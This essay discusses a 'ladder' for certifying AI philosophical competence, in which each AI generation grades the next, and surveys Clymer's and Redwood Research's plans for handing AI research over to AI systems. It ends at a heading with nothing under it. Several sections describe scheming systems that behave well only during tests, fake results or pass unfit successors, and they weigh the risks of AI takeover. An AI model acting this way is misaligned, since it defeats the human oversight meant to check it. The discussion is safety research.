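# Certifying AI philosophical competence tier by tier: humans judge the first AI systems, which judge the next

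## What philosophical competence is and why anyone would certify it

Companies and governments are letting AI systems make a growing share of their decisions, and some of those decisions depend on questions that philosophers have debated for centuries without settling. Several writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, therefore want systems that are good at philosophy and a way to identify them. In one proposal, called the ladder, human philosophers grade a first set of systems, those systems grade a more capable set, and so on past the point where a person could follow the work.

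Philosophical competence here means skill at reaching well-supported conclusions on questions with no agreed method for settling them. This is a working definition, and a deeper one is hard to find. One prize-winning entry in an essay competition defined philosophy as "the process of deriving novel ontologies", or roughly, finding new ways to divide the world into things that can be studied separately. Two of the judges, both philosophers, replied in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that this covers only part of what philosophers do.

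An example of this skill comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025), which contains 951 hand-rated criticisms of short position texts. One text argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument supposedly derives an "ought" from two plain facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better criticism targets the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true implies, among other things, that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do.

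Three human raters gave the bad objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, gave it 0.9 on the grounds that it exposed "a well-known fallacy". The model recognised the problem and could give the standard diagnosis from the literature, but it did not check whether that diagnosis fitted the sentence in question.

Competence is also different from holding the right opinions. Philosophers disagree about which opinions are right, so a grader who rewarded agreement would mostly measure how closely answers matched the grader's own views. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to score the quality of the reasoning and ignore the conclusion, unless it is so wrong (for example, that the Earth is flat) that the reasoning must have failed somewhere. Cooper and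 colleagues rely on the similar idea that people who will never agree on whether utilitarianism (the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being) is true can often agree that a given objection to it is sound or irrelevant.

Philosophical competence does not guarantee good intentions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do philosophy the way humans would endorse from being disposed to do it that way, and he worries more about the disposition. A superintelligent system would be able to predict how people would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might not be motivated to follow them. A system with good intentions could also fail because it lacks competence. Carlsmith imagines one that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that other considerations outweigh it, and begins to deceive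 people.

### Decisions that turn on philosophy

Suppose a company runs millions of copies of a system that may or may not be conscious. Whether it may delete them or make them work without pause depends on which minds count morally. Graham Clay (2026) notes in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* that Anthropic already has a research programme on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects that digital minds could become so numerous that, if they had political rights, they would make nearly all decisions. If so, people could make an enormous mistake either by denying moral standing to most of the beings who deserve it or by giving political control to machines that feel nothing.

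Another such decision is how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Totalism, for example, measures how good a population is by adding up everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory first subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare, so adding a life improves the world only if that life's welfare is above *c*. If *c* is 2, a world of 1,000 people with welfare 1 each scores 1,000 under totalism and −1,000 under the critical-level theory, while a world of 10 people with welfare 50 each scores 500 and 480. Totalism therefore ranks the larger world first, and the critical-level theory ranks it below an empty world. An AI system planning the settlement of space would have to decide how to handle this disagreement. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a "parliament" in which each theory gets seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection, but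 that proposal is itself a contestable philosophical position.

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Someone who treats the choice as evidence about the prediction expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. Someone who considers only what the choice causes takes both, because the money is already in place and the open box always adds $1,000. For people the problem is mostly academic, but two copies of one AI system bargaining with each other face nearly the same problem, because each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's. Carlsmith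 thinks it plausible that AI systems with the wrong approach to decision theory could cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

Carlsmith cautions against making too much of this. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. A system does not need sophisticated philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and when a well-behaved system is unsure, it can often just ask. He worries mainly about cases where asking doesn't work, and his central example is manipulation. A system far better than us at predicting our reactions may know that one wording of a question will get a yes and another a no. It then can't choose a wording without taking a stand on what counts as manipulating us.

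### Checkable questions and philosophical ones

A question is checkable if proof, experiment or events can later confirm its answer. Whether a chemical causes cancer is checkable, even if the check takes decades. Cooper and colleagues contrast checkable questions with what they call conceptual ones, which have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method, but on which we can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most philosophical questions are conceptual in this sense.

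Mathematics falls on the checkable side. One of their examples is whether there is a fast method for splitting any whole number into its prime factors. AI has moved quickly on questions of this sort. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 337 results on open mathematical problems. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Justin Weinberg (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the writing so bad that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". A machine can still check a badly written proof, but nobody has a machine that can check arguments about consciousness.

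Many questions mix the two kinds. For example, we can prove whether a set of rules for fair voting is self-contradictory, but not whether the rules capture what we mean by "fair". Forecasting falls in between in a different way. Nobody can check a prediction about 2040 today, but we can learn something by grading the same forecaster on shorter-term predictions. Carlsmith argues that philosophy, and ethics above all, never gets this kind of feedback. We can observe philosophers coming to agree, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

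None of this makes philosophical knowledge impossible. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we think we know many things we cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. The same essay includes a personal guess of maybe 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

### How well current systems do philosophy

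Bentham's Bulldog places the philosophical answers of current models above those of most undergraduates and somewhere below those of PhD students and professionals. This too is one reader's impression, not a measurement. David Strohmaier, who is optimistic about where the technology is going, reports in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that there is no well-documented case so far of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, and finds that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg sounds far more impressed. News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) quotes him as writing that a lightly guided model can produce, in a few hours, the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. The blog calls this hyperbole. Still, Strohmaier's and Weisberg's observations could both be true if most published papers consist of minor technical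 points.

Philosophers use these systems. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure varies with the detection software. It measures use and is little evidence of quality. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) describes AI-written referee reports as well as AI-written articles, so a journal's acceptance of a paper does not show that a human expert approved it.

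MoReBench is a set of moral dilemmas. For each one, professional philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models answered the dilemmas, even the best ones missed many of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave models the philosophers' own task of writing the lists. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models contained 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' free answers contained 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier work underrated the models.

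Perhaps it did, but another of their results gives reason for doubt. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of the philosophers' points in its lists, while its free answers scored only 54%. A model this weak came within eight percentage points of the best one on lists, so writing them can't test much of what separates good philosophers from bad ones. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that the lists show what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a reasoned answer is a separate ability.

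When each tier of AI systems judges the next, the ability to judge philosophy matters at least as much as the ability to write it. Cooper and colleagues tested this ability by having models rank criticisms of the same text and comparing the rankings with a human expert's. Their error score counts the pairs a model puts in the wrong order, weighting each by the gap between the expert's ratings. Random ranking scored 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, cut that by a little over half, to 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it doesn't carry over. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The test also relied on essentially one person's ratings,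 Emery Cooper's, and that limitation is harder to overcome with better models.

Human judges can be inconsistent too. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars repeatedly denied in interviews that AI does real philosophy. When they rated anonymous texts, the same scholars credited the AI-written ones with the kind of originality they associated with human work. The sample is small, but it would be sensible to hide authorship from philosophers who grade AI systems.

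Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) is also under way. Entrants submitted philosophy essays written mainly by AI, and the judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

### Certification and where the idea came from

People would want a certificate partly because they can't assess every argument on its face, so they rely on evidence about who wrote it. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that an expert human author is evidence that a view is worth thinking about at all. Text from an AI system lacks that evidence, and once the system reasons beyond the reader's ability, reading more carefully won't help much.

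To certify a system is to judge, on stated evidence, that it is competent enough to rely on, including as a judge of other systems. A tier is one generation of AI systems in the ladder, and humans judge the first tier. The evidence can be delicate. Clay describes an AI laboratory that must decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests it has just passed. A similar problem arises at every step of the ladder after the first, because AI systems set the tests for other AI systems.

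A certificate of competence also doesn't show whether a system is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal, for instance by behaving well only during tests. A scheming system could reason well in its examination and then pass a successor it knows to be unfit. Bentham's Bulldog therefore asks for strong evidence against scheming as a separate condition before any handover, the point at which AI systems do nearly all the work of building, checking and directing their successors.

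Scalable oversight, the general name for methods by which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system, often with AI help, is an older idea than the ladder. Two versions date from 2018. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested that year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI system and combines the answers. The next system learns to match the combined result, and the process repeats. In recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, people first train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use those assistants to help evaluate a system doing something harder. In 2022 Leike, by then at OpenAI, proposed a way for researchers to avoid having to solve all of alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. They could build one system aligned enough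 to do alignment research, check its work, and let it help align its more capable successors. His proposal assumed that this research would be easier to check than to produce.

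## The ladder: philosophers grade the first AI, which grades the next

Leike wanted each AI system to help align the next. The ladder applies a similar idea to philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog calls it the "escalating ladder plan" and notes that it resembles scalable oversight, but gives it only a few paragraphs and leaves most of the practical details open.

### The steps

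Human philosophers first design evaluations and grade AI systems on them, and developers modify the systems to make them more competent. If philosophers can recognise excellent work that they couldn't have written themselves, they can keep grading after the systems have caught up with them. In the long run, this should produce a first tier of AI systems that is somewhat better at philosophy than most human philosophers, which is all the plan requires from humans.

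The first tier then grades the second while the second is still in training, the second grades the third, and so on. Each round trains the new systems up to the limit of what their judges can competently assess. Because the new systems are better philosophers than their judges, they should be able to assess work that their judges can't.

Someone has to check that the first tier is good enough before it starts judging. In an earlier essay on handing decisions to AI, Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether they consider the systems better than the best humans, and building philosophy benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The systems should also sometimes hold moral views that people don't, and change their minds when they meet new evidence. A lot depends on this test, because Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that once we are assured of the systems' skill,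 we ask them whether there are any objective moral truths.

The modifying step could go wrong without anyone noticing. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated criticisms, the long criticisms the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, while the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The researchers suspect that a model could score well "in meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. Training a system on grades like these might produce one that favors long texts in a certain style.

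Developers could also train several different AI systems as judges, have them train the next generation, and see where the results converge. Bentham's Bulldog would trust the systems on subjects where they agree, though systems that learned from the same books may share the same mistakes.

### Grading the reasoning: an example

The graders are supposed to judge how well a system reasons, whether or not they like its answer. If the first graders were utilitarians who instead gave higher marks to utilitarian answers, the first tier would lean utilitarian and might well grade the second tier the same way. The views of the system at the top would then mostly reflect what a few philosophers believed at the start.

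Newcomb's problem is a good test because philosophers have argued about it for decades without settling it. In the problem, a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take it alone, and an open box always holds $1,000. One-boxers take only the closed box, and two-boxers take both.

Imagine that philosophers ask two AI systems for a short essay on what to do. The first system defends one-boxing and the second defends two-boxing. An invented grading sheet might look like this:

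| What the grader looks for | Points available | One-boxing essay | Two-boxing essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the problem correctly, including that the predictor has already acted | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Works out the payoffs correctly | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Puts the opposing argument as its supporters would | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers that argument without just repeating its own view | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Faces a case that is awkward for its own view | 3 | 3 | 2 |
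| Total | 20 | 17 | 16 |

The one-boxing system treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, a one-boxer should expect $1,000,000 × *p*, and a two-boxer should expect $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. The first amount is larger whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The system must then address the case of a friend who wishes you well and has looked inside the closed box. Whatever she saw, she hopes you will take both boxes. The system replies that people who follow the friend's reasoning predictably get about $1,000, while one-boxers get $1,000,000.

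The two-boxing system starts from a different probability, *q*, that the closed box is already full. Nothing you do now can change *q*. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. The system says one-boxers are rich because the predictor made them a better offer, which doesn't show that they chose well once they had the offer. It also admits that before the predictor acts, a two-boxer would gladly pay to become the sort of person who takes one box.

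A grader on either side could give both essays high marks. The same grader should fail a third essay that argues for one-boxing on the grounds that "the predictor is never wrong". That essay misstates the problem and ignores the case for two-boxing, so it might get 3 points out of 20, even if one-boxing turns out to be correct.

The rule makes an exception for conclusions as wrong as a flat Earth. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent would be taking only the open box, which pays exactly $1,000. Taking both boxes never pays less, so one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that taking only the open box is a mistake.

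The exception needs a limit, since a grader who finds two-boxing absurd could use it to fail every two-boxer. Graders could apply it only to conclusions that every side rejects, but they might then still fail some of the truths we want the higher tiers to discover, because truths that people have missed may look absurd to everyone alive today. Forethought lists a closely related worry among the topics of its podcast episode with the plan's author, namely that selecting against moral outputs that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre.

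### How neutral can a grader be?

A grader's own opinion can most easily influence the fourth row of the sheet. A two-boxer may think the reply "one-boxers get rich" misses the point and give it 1 out of 5, while a one-boxer may give it 5. The essay's total is then 15 or 19, depending on who marks it.

Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem and give one-boxing as an example. If a text rests on the claim that you should one-box and a critic simply denies it, the rater more or less has to decide who is right. The instructions to raters reduce the problem somewhat. Raters give appeals to authority no credit for strength, so a critic can't refute a view by reporting that most philosophers reject it. When an argument depends on an intuition, raters combine their own reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive.

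They also tested how far raters could agree. Four people rated 52 criticisms, two others rated some of them, and the group then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a criticism's conclusion was correct came to largely agree on how strong the criticism was, as graders on the ladder must be able to do. Three disagreements stayed large. In one, raters differed on how compelling they found an example about freedom in which one person is born without legs and the government takes another person's legs.

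This is only partly encouraging, because a gap of 0.3 could easily decide which of two good systems passes. The raters were also a small group who worked together, and the researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results. They think rating arguments makes the process much less subjective but not fully objective, and that seems right for Newcomb essays too.

A grading sheet can also be unfair for reasons unrelated to its authors' opinions. Zhu and Lazar re-examined the sheets that philosophers had written for the moral dilemmas in MoReBench and found that 44% of the criteria were less general than the benchmark's instructions required. When they rewrote these criteria to follow the instructions, models' scores for the same answers rose by 18.4 points on average.

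They also compared what the philosophers' sheets and the models' sheets left out. On 100 of the dilemmas, the philosophers' sheets missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' sheets missed of the philosophers'. Some of those extra points may be padding, but a fixed sheet can reward only what its writers thought of. If a system produced a new and decisive argument about Newcomb's problem, none of the five rows above would give it much credit. The grader would have to recognise the argument's quality without the sheet's help, and the case for the ladder depends on the claim that graders can do this.

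### The argument for the ladder

The reasoning behind the plan can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent judge can recognise philosophy that is better than anything the judge could produce.
2. This holds at every level of competence, including levels that no human has reached.
3. As systems become more skilled by this standard, their conclusions get closer to the truth.
4. Therefore, a ladder that starts with human philosophers can lead to AI systems that get the right answers to philosophical questions, or close to them.

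Bentham's Bulldog supports the first premise with the example of Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who died in 2017. It is easier to know that Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at that level. Most people who have read some philosophy would probably agree. But readers today judge Parfit's work after other philosophers have spent decades attacking and defending it, whereas a judge on the ladder would have only a new text. The judge's task is also harder than recognizing that Parfit is better than the average philosopher, because it may have to compare two systems that are both better at philosophy than the judge.

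The author gives less support for the second premise. The author concedes that at some level of competence the ability to recognise good philosophy might no longer exceed the ability to do it, but argues that the pattern seems to hold in philosophy and other fields, so it would be "a bit surprising" if it abruptly stopped.

The ladder could also stall gradually. Suppose we could measure competence in points, and human judges can recognise work up to 10 points above their own. If every tier has the same 10-point margin, ten tiers gain 100 points and there is no ceiling. But if each tier's margin is half the previous one, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. Every tier can still recognise better work than it can produce, as the second premise requires, but the ladder adds little after the first few tiers. So the plan also requires that the margin not shrink too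 fast, which is a stronger claim than its author defends.

### Does skill lead to truth?

The third premise is the most philosophical and gets the most attention in the essay. Its main support is that humans already know things that no one can verify. We know that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false memories in place. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. Both stories are internally consistent, and no experiment rules them out. If we can still know that they are false, good reasoning must involve more than avoiding contradictions, and whatever lets us know such things might also work in an AI system.

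Someone could object that some of these truths are facts about us. If what is right is just what we would value under ideal conditions, it is no surprise that we have some insight into it. But according to the essay, this can't explain knowledge of other unverifiable matters, such as whether God exists, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

I find it hard to see how far the easy examples carry over to the hard questions.

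The ladder is meant for questions that philosophers dispute, unlike the leprechaun example. The essay's most useful example is probably logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless unless observation could confirm it or it is true by definition. Serious philosophers once believed this, and today's philosophers plausibly know that it is false. That looks like progress on a question whose answer can't be verified, although ruling out one theory is easier than finding the right one.

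The author concedes that skill might not lead to a single answer. Perhaps the ideal utilitarian is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal Kantian, who thinks that some duties hold whatever the consequences. Different ladders might then never converge. Against this, Bentham's Bulldog points out that anyone competent enough at biology can see that evolution is true, and suggests that enough competence at philosophy would do the same for certain moral theories. But biologists can check their theories against fossils and genes, so the comparison partly assumes what it is supposed to support.

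Another doubt comes from the essay's discussion of whether superintelligent systems would be good at philosophy by default. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system with bad starting points would stay wrong. This matters more for the ladder because its graders try not to penalise conclusions. If two systems reasoned equally well from different intuitions about, say, whether animal pain matters, a strictly neutral grader would have to give them the same mark.

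An AI system that feels nothing might be unable to see why pain is bad. One reply in the essay is that systems trained on human writing pick up many human judgements, and current models already classify pointless, intense pain as bad. The other is that, if this isn't enough, people could build conscious systems to do the moral thinking.

### The author's odds

Bentham's Bulldog guesses, without giving a date, that there is a 60% chance people could in principle build AI systems that find the right moral answers. That figure covers every possible method, including the one Bentham's Bulldog calls arguably the most promising, Carl Shulman's plan to test ways of reasoning on checkable questions. The ladder is only one of these methods, so anyone who accepts the 60% should give it at most a 60% chance of producing such systems, and probably a good deal less. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's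 Bulldog for Forethought, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the ladder needs it to.

The essay also makes a separate, weaker claim that AI systems will likely get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't find them. It gives no number for this. The claim depends much less on the ladder, and perhaps only on the first tier, since systems somewhat better than the best human philosophers would be enough to make it true.

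The difference between the two claims matters a great deal to Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks that with systems of that kind we would probably still lose most of the future's potential value. In the essay on handing decisions to AI, the author guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of a world run on the right one, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, AI systems that only managed a good compromise would make the future more than ten times as valuable as it would be with no moral guidance, but still miss over 90% of the possible value.

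## Handover plans in which each AI generation improves the judgement of the next

The ladder is a way of getting good philosophy out of AI. Other writers who describe AI systems approving their successors have a more practical worry. They expect AI companies to let AI systems build and check the next ones because people will be too slow, and someone has to decide when that is acceptable. Philosophy matters here because the work includes decisions that nobody can check.

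Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published one such plan in February 2025. A year later, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out another in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. Both plans certify a whole system for a job, much as a company appoints a head of research. Philosophical competence is one of the requirements for that job, whereas tier-by-tier certification passes or fails a system on philosophy alone.

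### Replacing the human researchers

Clymer says his goal is to put himself out of a job. He thinks human safety researchers should concentrate on safely replacing themselves with AI and leave superintelligent systems to their replacements, because weaker systems are easier to evaluate. The replacements may have little time, but if they get six months and work ten times as fast as people, they can do about five years of human work.

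A company can hand over to AI systems without deciding to. Clymer considers the handover complete once AI systems do most of the company's AI software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. He imagines a researcher in charge of AI agents that finish 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, which would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. The researcher could still press "approve" but would have no idea if the agents were faking their results.

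He describes three ways to hand over on purpose and compares them to filling a job:

- The company builds one system and leaves it to finish the whole task of creating safe superintelligence. This is like hiring an experienced project manager.
- The company builds a system whose only task is to produce a more capable successor and hand over to it. This is like hiring a recruiter, who might hire another recruiter.
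- The company builds an adviser and asks it whether it should be trusted with either of those jobs. This is like asking a credible friend whether they would be good in the role.

The recruiter version is closest to the ladder, and Clymer calls it the most promising plan he knows of for keeping much more capable systems safe. The adviser version sounds circular, though the adviser could run experiments and give more than a yes-or-no answer. Clymer would combine the approaches, partly because a company relying only on an adviser might not know what the adviser should think about.

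### Safer than human oversight

Clymer assesses a handover by comparing two versions of the same organisation, one with human staff and one with AI agents in their posts, and asking which is safer. Keeping people in charge of oversight also carries risks, because staff may leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with a misbehaving system or make mistakes. Handing over is safer if the agents meet two conditions.

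Under the *capability condition*, the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything that bears on the task. That includes engineering, machine-learning research, conceptual ability, foreseeing the effects of their actions and staying alert to ways they might be wrong. Clymer would check this roughly as an employer would, by interviewing the agents and watching them work. New agents have no track record, so he would also train them without, for example, the safety research of 2024 and see whether they rediscover it.

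The *trust condition* requires the agents to be more trustworthy than the people they replace. Clymer means they are about as safe as they look in tests and will stay that way until the job is done. He expects this to be harder to verify than capability, because a scheming system would do well in an interview.

Philosophical capability may be nearly as hard to verify. Rediscovery is a good test when there are known results to rediscover, but ethics has few, so we are left with interviews. Clymer expects conversation to give us much of our sense of what the agents can do, and observes that the most capable people he knows are also great talkers. But a fluent talker can be a poor philosopher, as Claude Opus 4 was on the argument about Aunt Dahlia.

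Clymer would have the agents do little moral philosophy. When a reader worried about agents that behave well but reason badly about new moral problems, he replied that they won't need to reason about such problems, at least when the stakes are high. Developers train them to follow instructions and can forbid anything obviously bad. This arrangement seems unlikely to last if the same agents make almost every decision about their successors.

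A handover can also meet the comparative standard and still be very dangerous. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of going disastrously wrong under human oversight and a 4% chance under AI oversight, independently of the others. The chance of getting through ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with humans and 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, with AI agents. The agents are the better choice at every step, but the process still ends in disaster about a third of the time. Clymer accepts this and sets absolute risk aside because he thinks it would be difficult to assess.

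The standard also gets easier to meet over time. Once human overseers can no longer follow the work, almost any competent system will do better than they do, so "safer than human oversight" is a much weaker claim about the tenth generation than about the first. The standard also compares only two options, handing over to AI and keeping human oversight. A company that could stop for a few years would have a third, which might be better than both.

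### The argument by induction

The agents' job could amount to years of human work, and testing them on anything that long would cost a great deal. Clymer's solution is to test them well enough to cover the start of the job and have them extend the tests as the tasks get harder. The argument has two starting conditions:

1. At the start, the agents behave as safely as human researchers would. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so they question one another and look for signs that any of them is faking good behaviour.
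2. At the start, the agents don't all go wrong in the same circumstances. One agent's failures are no more correlated with another's than with a human overseer's.

Let S(N) be the claim that at step N the agents maintain their own safety as well as humans would have. The two conditions are supposed to establish S(0). Clymer then claims that S(N) implies S(N+1), because agents that are good at keeping themselves safe will also preserve their ability to do so. By induction, S(N) holds at every step until the job is finished.

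The second condition exists partly because of philosophy. Clymer writes that if the agents were all copies of one another, a single idea such as "a bit of philosophy" could spread through the whole population and change its values. No agent would be left to object, whereas a human overseer might have noticed the idea spreading and been unconvinced by it. This condition looks hard to meet because agents from one company would probably share most of their training and assumptions, and judges with so much in common tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors).

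The argument depends mostly on the step from S(N) to S(N+1), and Clymer gives little support for it. In mathematics, an inductive step is proved for every N, but here the agents and their tasks change at each step, so whatever kept the agents safe at step 5 might not work at step 6. Clymer thinks small errors might correct themselves, like a ball rolling back to the middle of a bowl, but says he doesn't know whether they would. Some readers rejected the starting point too, arguing that people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones can't train a system that can.

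Still, Clymer expected in February 2025 that within a couple of years companies would be able to make strong arguments for handing over, if they needed to.

### The Basin of Good Deference

Redwood Research's essay gives philosophy a much larger role. In the essay, deferring to AI systems means a handover that also leaves them to manage outside dangers, such as rival AI projects, and to make strategic decisions. Redwood mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming and asks what else could go wrong.

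If companies follow their likely default path, the authors expect somewhat more of the risk to come from AI systems that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from systems that scheme. For a careful company with months to spare, they expect scheming to make up most of the remaining risk.

They count wisdom among the necessary abilities because parts of the job are philosophical. The systems may have to decide which decision theory to use and what to think of acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate because each can work out what the other would do, a problem related to Newcomb's. They may also have to decide whether to commit a crime that would substantially lower the chance of an AI takeover. If a rival company's system is already using superhuman persuasion on the government, they may have to decide how persuasive a well-behaved system can be when it lobbies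 the same officials. The systems would get no feedback on their answers to these questions, and a hasty commitment on some of them could be catastrophic.

However, Greenblatt and Stastny want humans to decide the largest questions of value, including how Earth should be governed in the long run and what should happen to the rest of the universe. Until humans have decided, they want the AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that the systems follow the orders of some human group, are honest with it and don't interfere with its ability to correct them. These systems don't have to find the right moral theory, as those in the top tier do, but they need enough philosophical judgement to get through a dangerous period without closing off humans' choices on these questions.

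The first systems don't have to be perfect, because they can work on improving their successors. If they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that their successors are more so, they are in what the essay calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose all three qualities are scored together out of 100, and the edge of the basin is at 60. A system that scores 65 might build a successor that scores 70, which builds one that scores 78, while a system that scores 55 might build one that scores 45. A small difference at the start would then decide whether later systems get better or worse.

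This requires more than Clymer's induction, in which each generation only has to do as well as humans would have done. It also differs from the ladder because the systems research how to make their successors wiser, as well as grading them. Wisdom probably has to improve by more than it would through ordinary gains in capability.

That research takes extra effort, which the paper calls a tax. If reaching the next level of capability takes 100 units of effort and staying in the basin at that level takes another 50, the tax is 50%. The paper allows for a tax anywhere from negligible to ten times the effort spent on capability. A company with a high tax and a short lead could fall behind a less careful rival, although its systems might be able to gain more time, for example by helping to negotiate agreements.

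The authors write that it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to reach, and even "whether this is real". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, and worry more that it may be very hard to reach. If there is no basin, companies could still defer to AI on other tasks but would need another way to reach a safe future, such as a pause of several decades.

Their most optimistic estimate is a ">90%?" chance, question mark included, that the systems successfully manage the risks, given a good start and a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month. The good start is the difficult part. If a company had a 50% chance of achieving one and a 90% chance of success afterwards, this route would have a 45% chance overall. They also warn that deferring in a rush poses "huge risks". Greenblatt was more pessimistic in a rough draft of an alignment roadmap that he later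 wrote with Thomas Larsen for a responsible company one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. They concede that the most likely outcome of following the plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

### As good as the best human experts

Redwood Research acknowledges that nobody really knows how wise the first systems have to be, but suggests that they should match top human experts in safety research and in the judgement needed to make the whole situation go well. They would have to stay that good through the equivalent of decades of work, though later systems could help to extend the period.

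The top experts disagree, which is an obvious difficulty. Greenblatt names four people whose standards of reasoning would probably all be good enough: Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares. This is a wide range, since Kaplan is a senior scientist at Anthropic and Soares wants the world to stop building superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks that mistakes within the range would mostly just slow progress, perhaps by a factor of five. Evidence would settle many disagreements, and there would be enough AI labour to pursue several approaches at once.

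That is more convincing for research than for philosophy. A company can pay for two lines of research and drop the one that fails, but it can't both commit a crime and refrain from it, and no later experiment will show which choice was right. One reader pointed out that the experts don't mix their colleagues' views with their own when making decisions, so it is odd to expect a company to build systems that do. Greenblatt agreed that companies might not want to build them.

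A certificate for the whole job can also hide weak philosophy. Under the essay's plan, a system's strengths can make up for some of its weaknesses, and under both plans people can temporarily fill in for a missing skill. A system that was superb at engineering and mediocre at ethics might therefore look like an excellent candidate overall, while a grader on the ladder would fail it.

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they let AI systems get into a position where the systems could successfully betray them. They hand over decisions when the systems decide what happens in practice, even if a person still signs off, as a vizier might decide whether a kingdom goes to war while a child king rules in name. The draft also describes a charity's board choosing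 a chief executive. A candidate might be completely honest and always obey the board, yet have a different philosophy or appetite for risk and take the charity somewhere the board never wanted to go. Evidence that a system won't betray anyone is therefore not enough to show that it should make the decisions.

A comment on the draft, evidently by Greenblatt, defines deference as handing over roughly 100% of the safety decisions at an AI company. He thinks this will go well only if the systems are wise and competent even on questions that are extremely hard to check, actually try to do what people want on those questions, and don't seek power for themselves. He suspects that a lack of wisdom or effort may be a bigger obstacle in practice than power-seeking. He also thinks it could be right to defer to the systems despite a serious chance that they are scheming, if the alternatives are worse.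 Clymer's comparative standard also permits this.

### The case for handing over early

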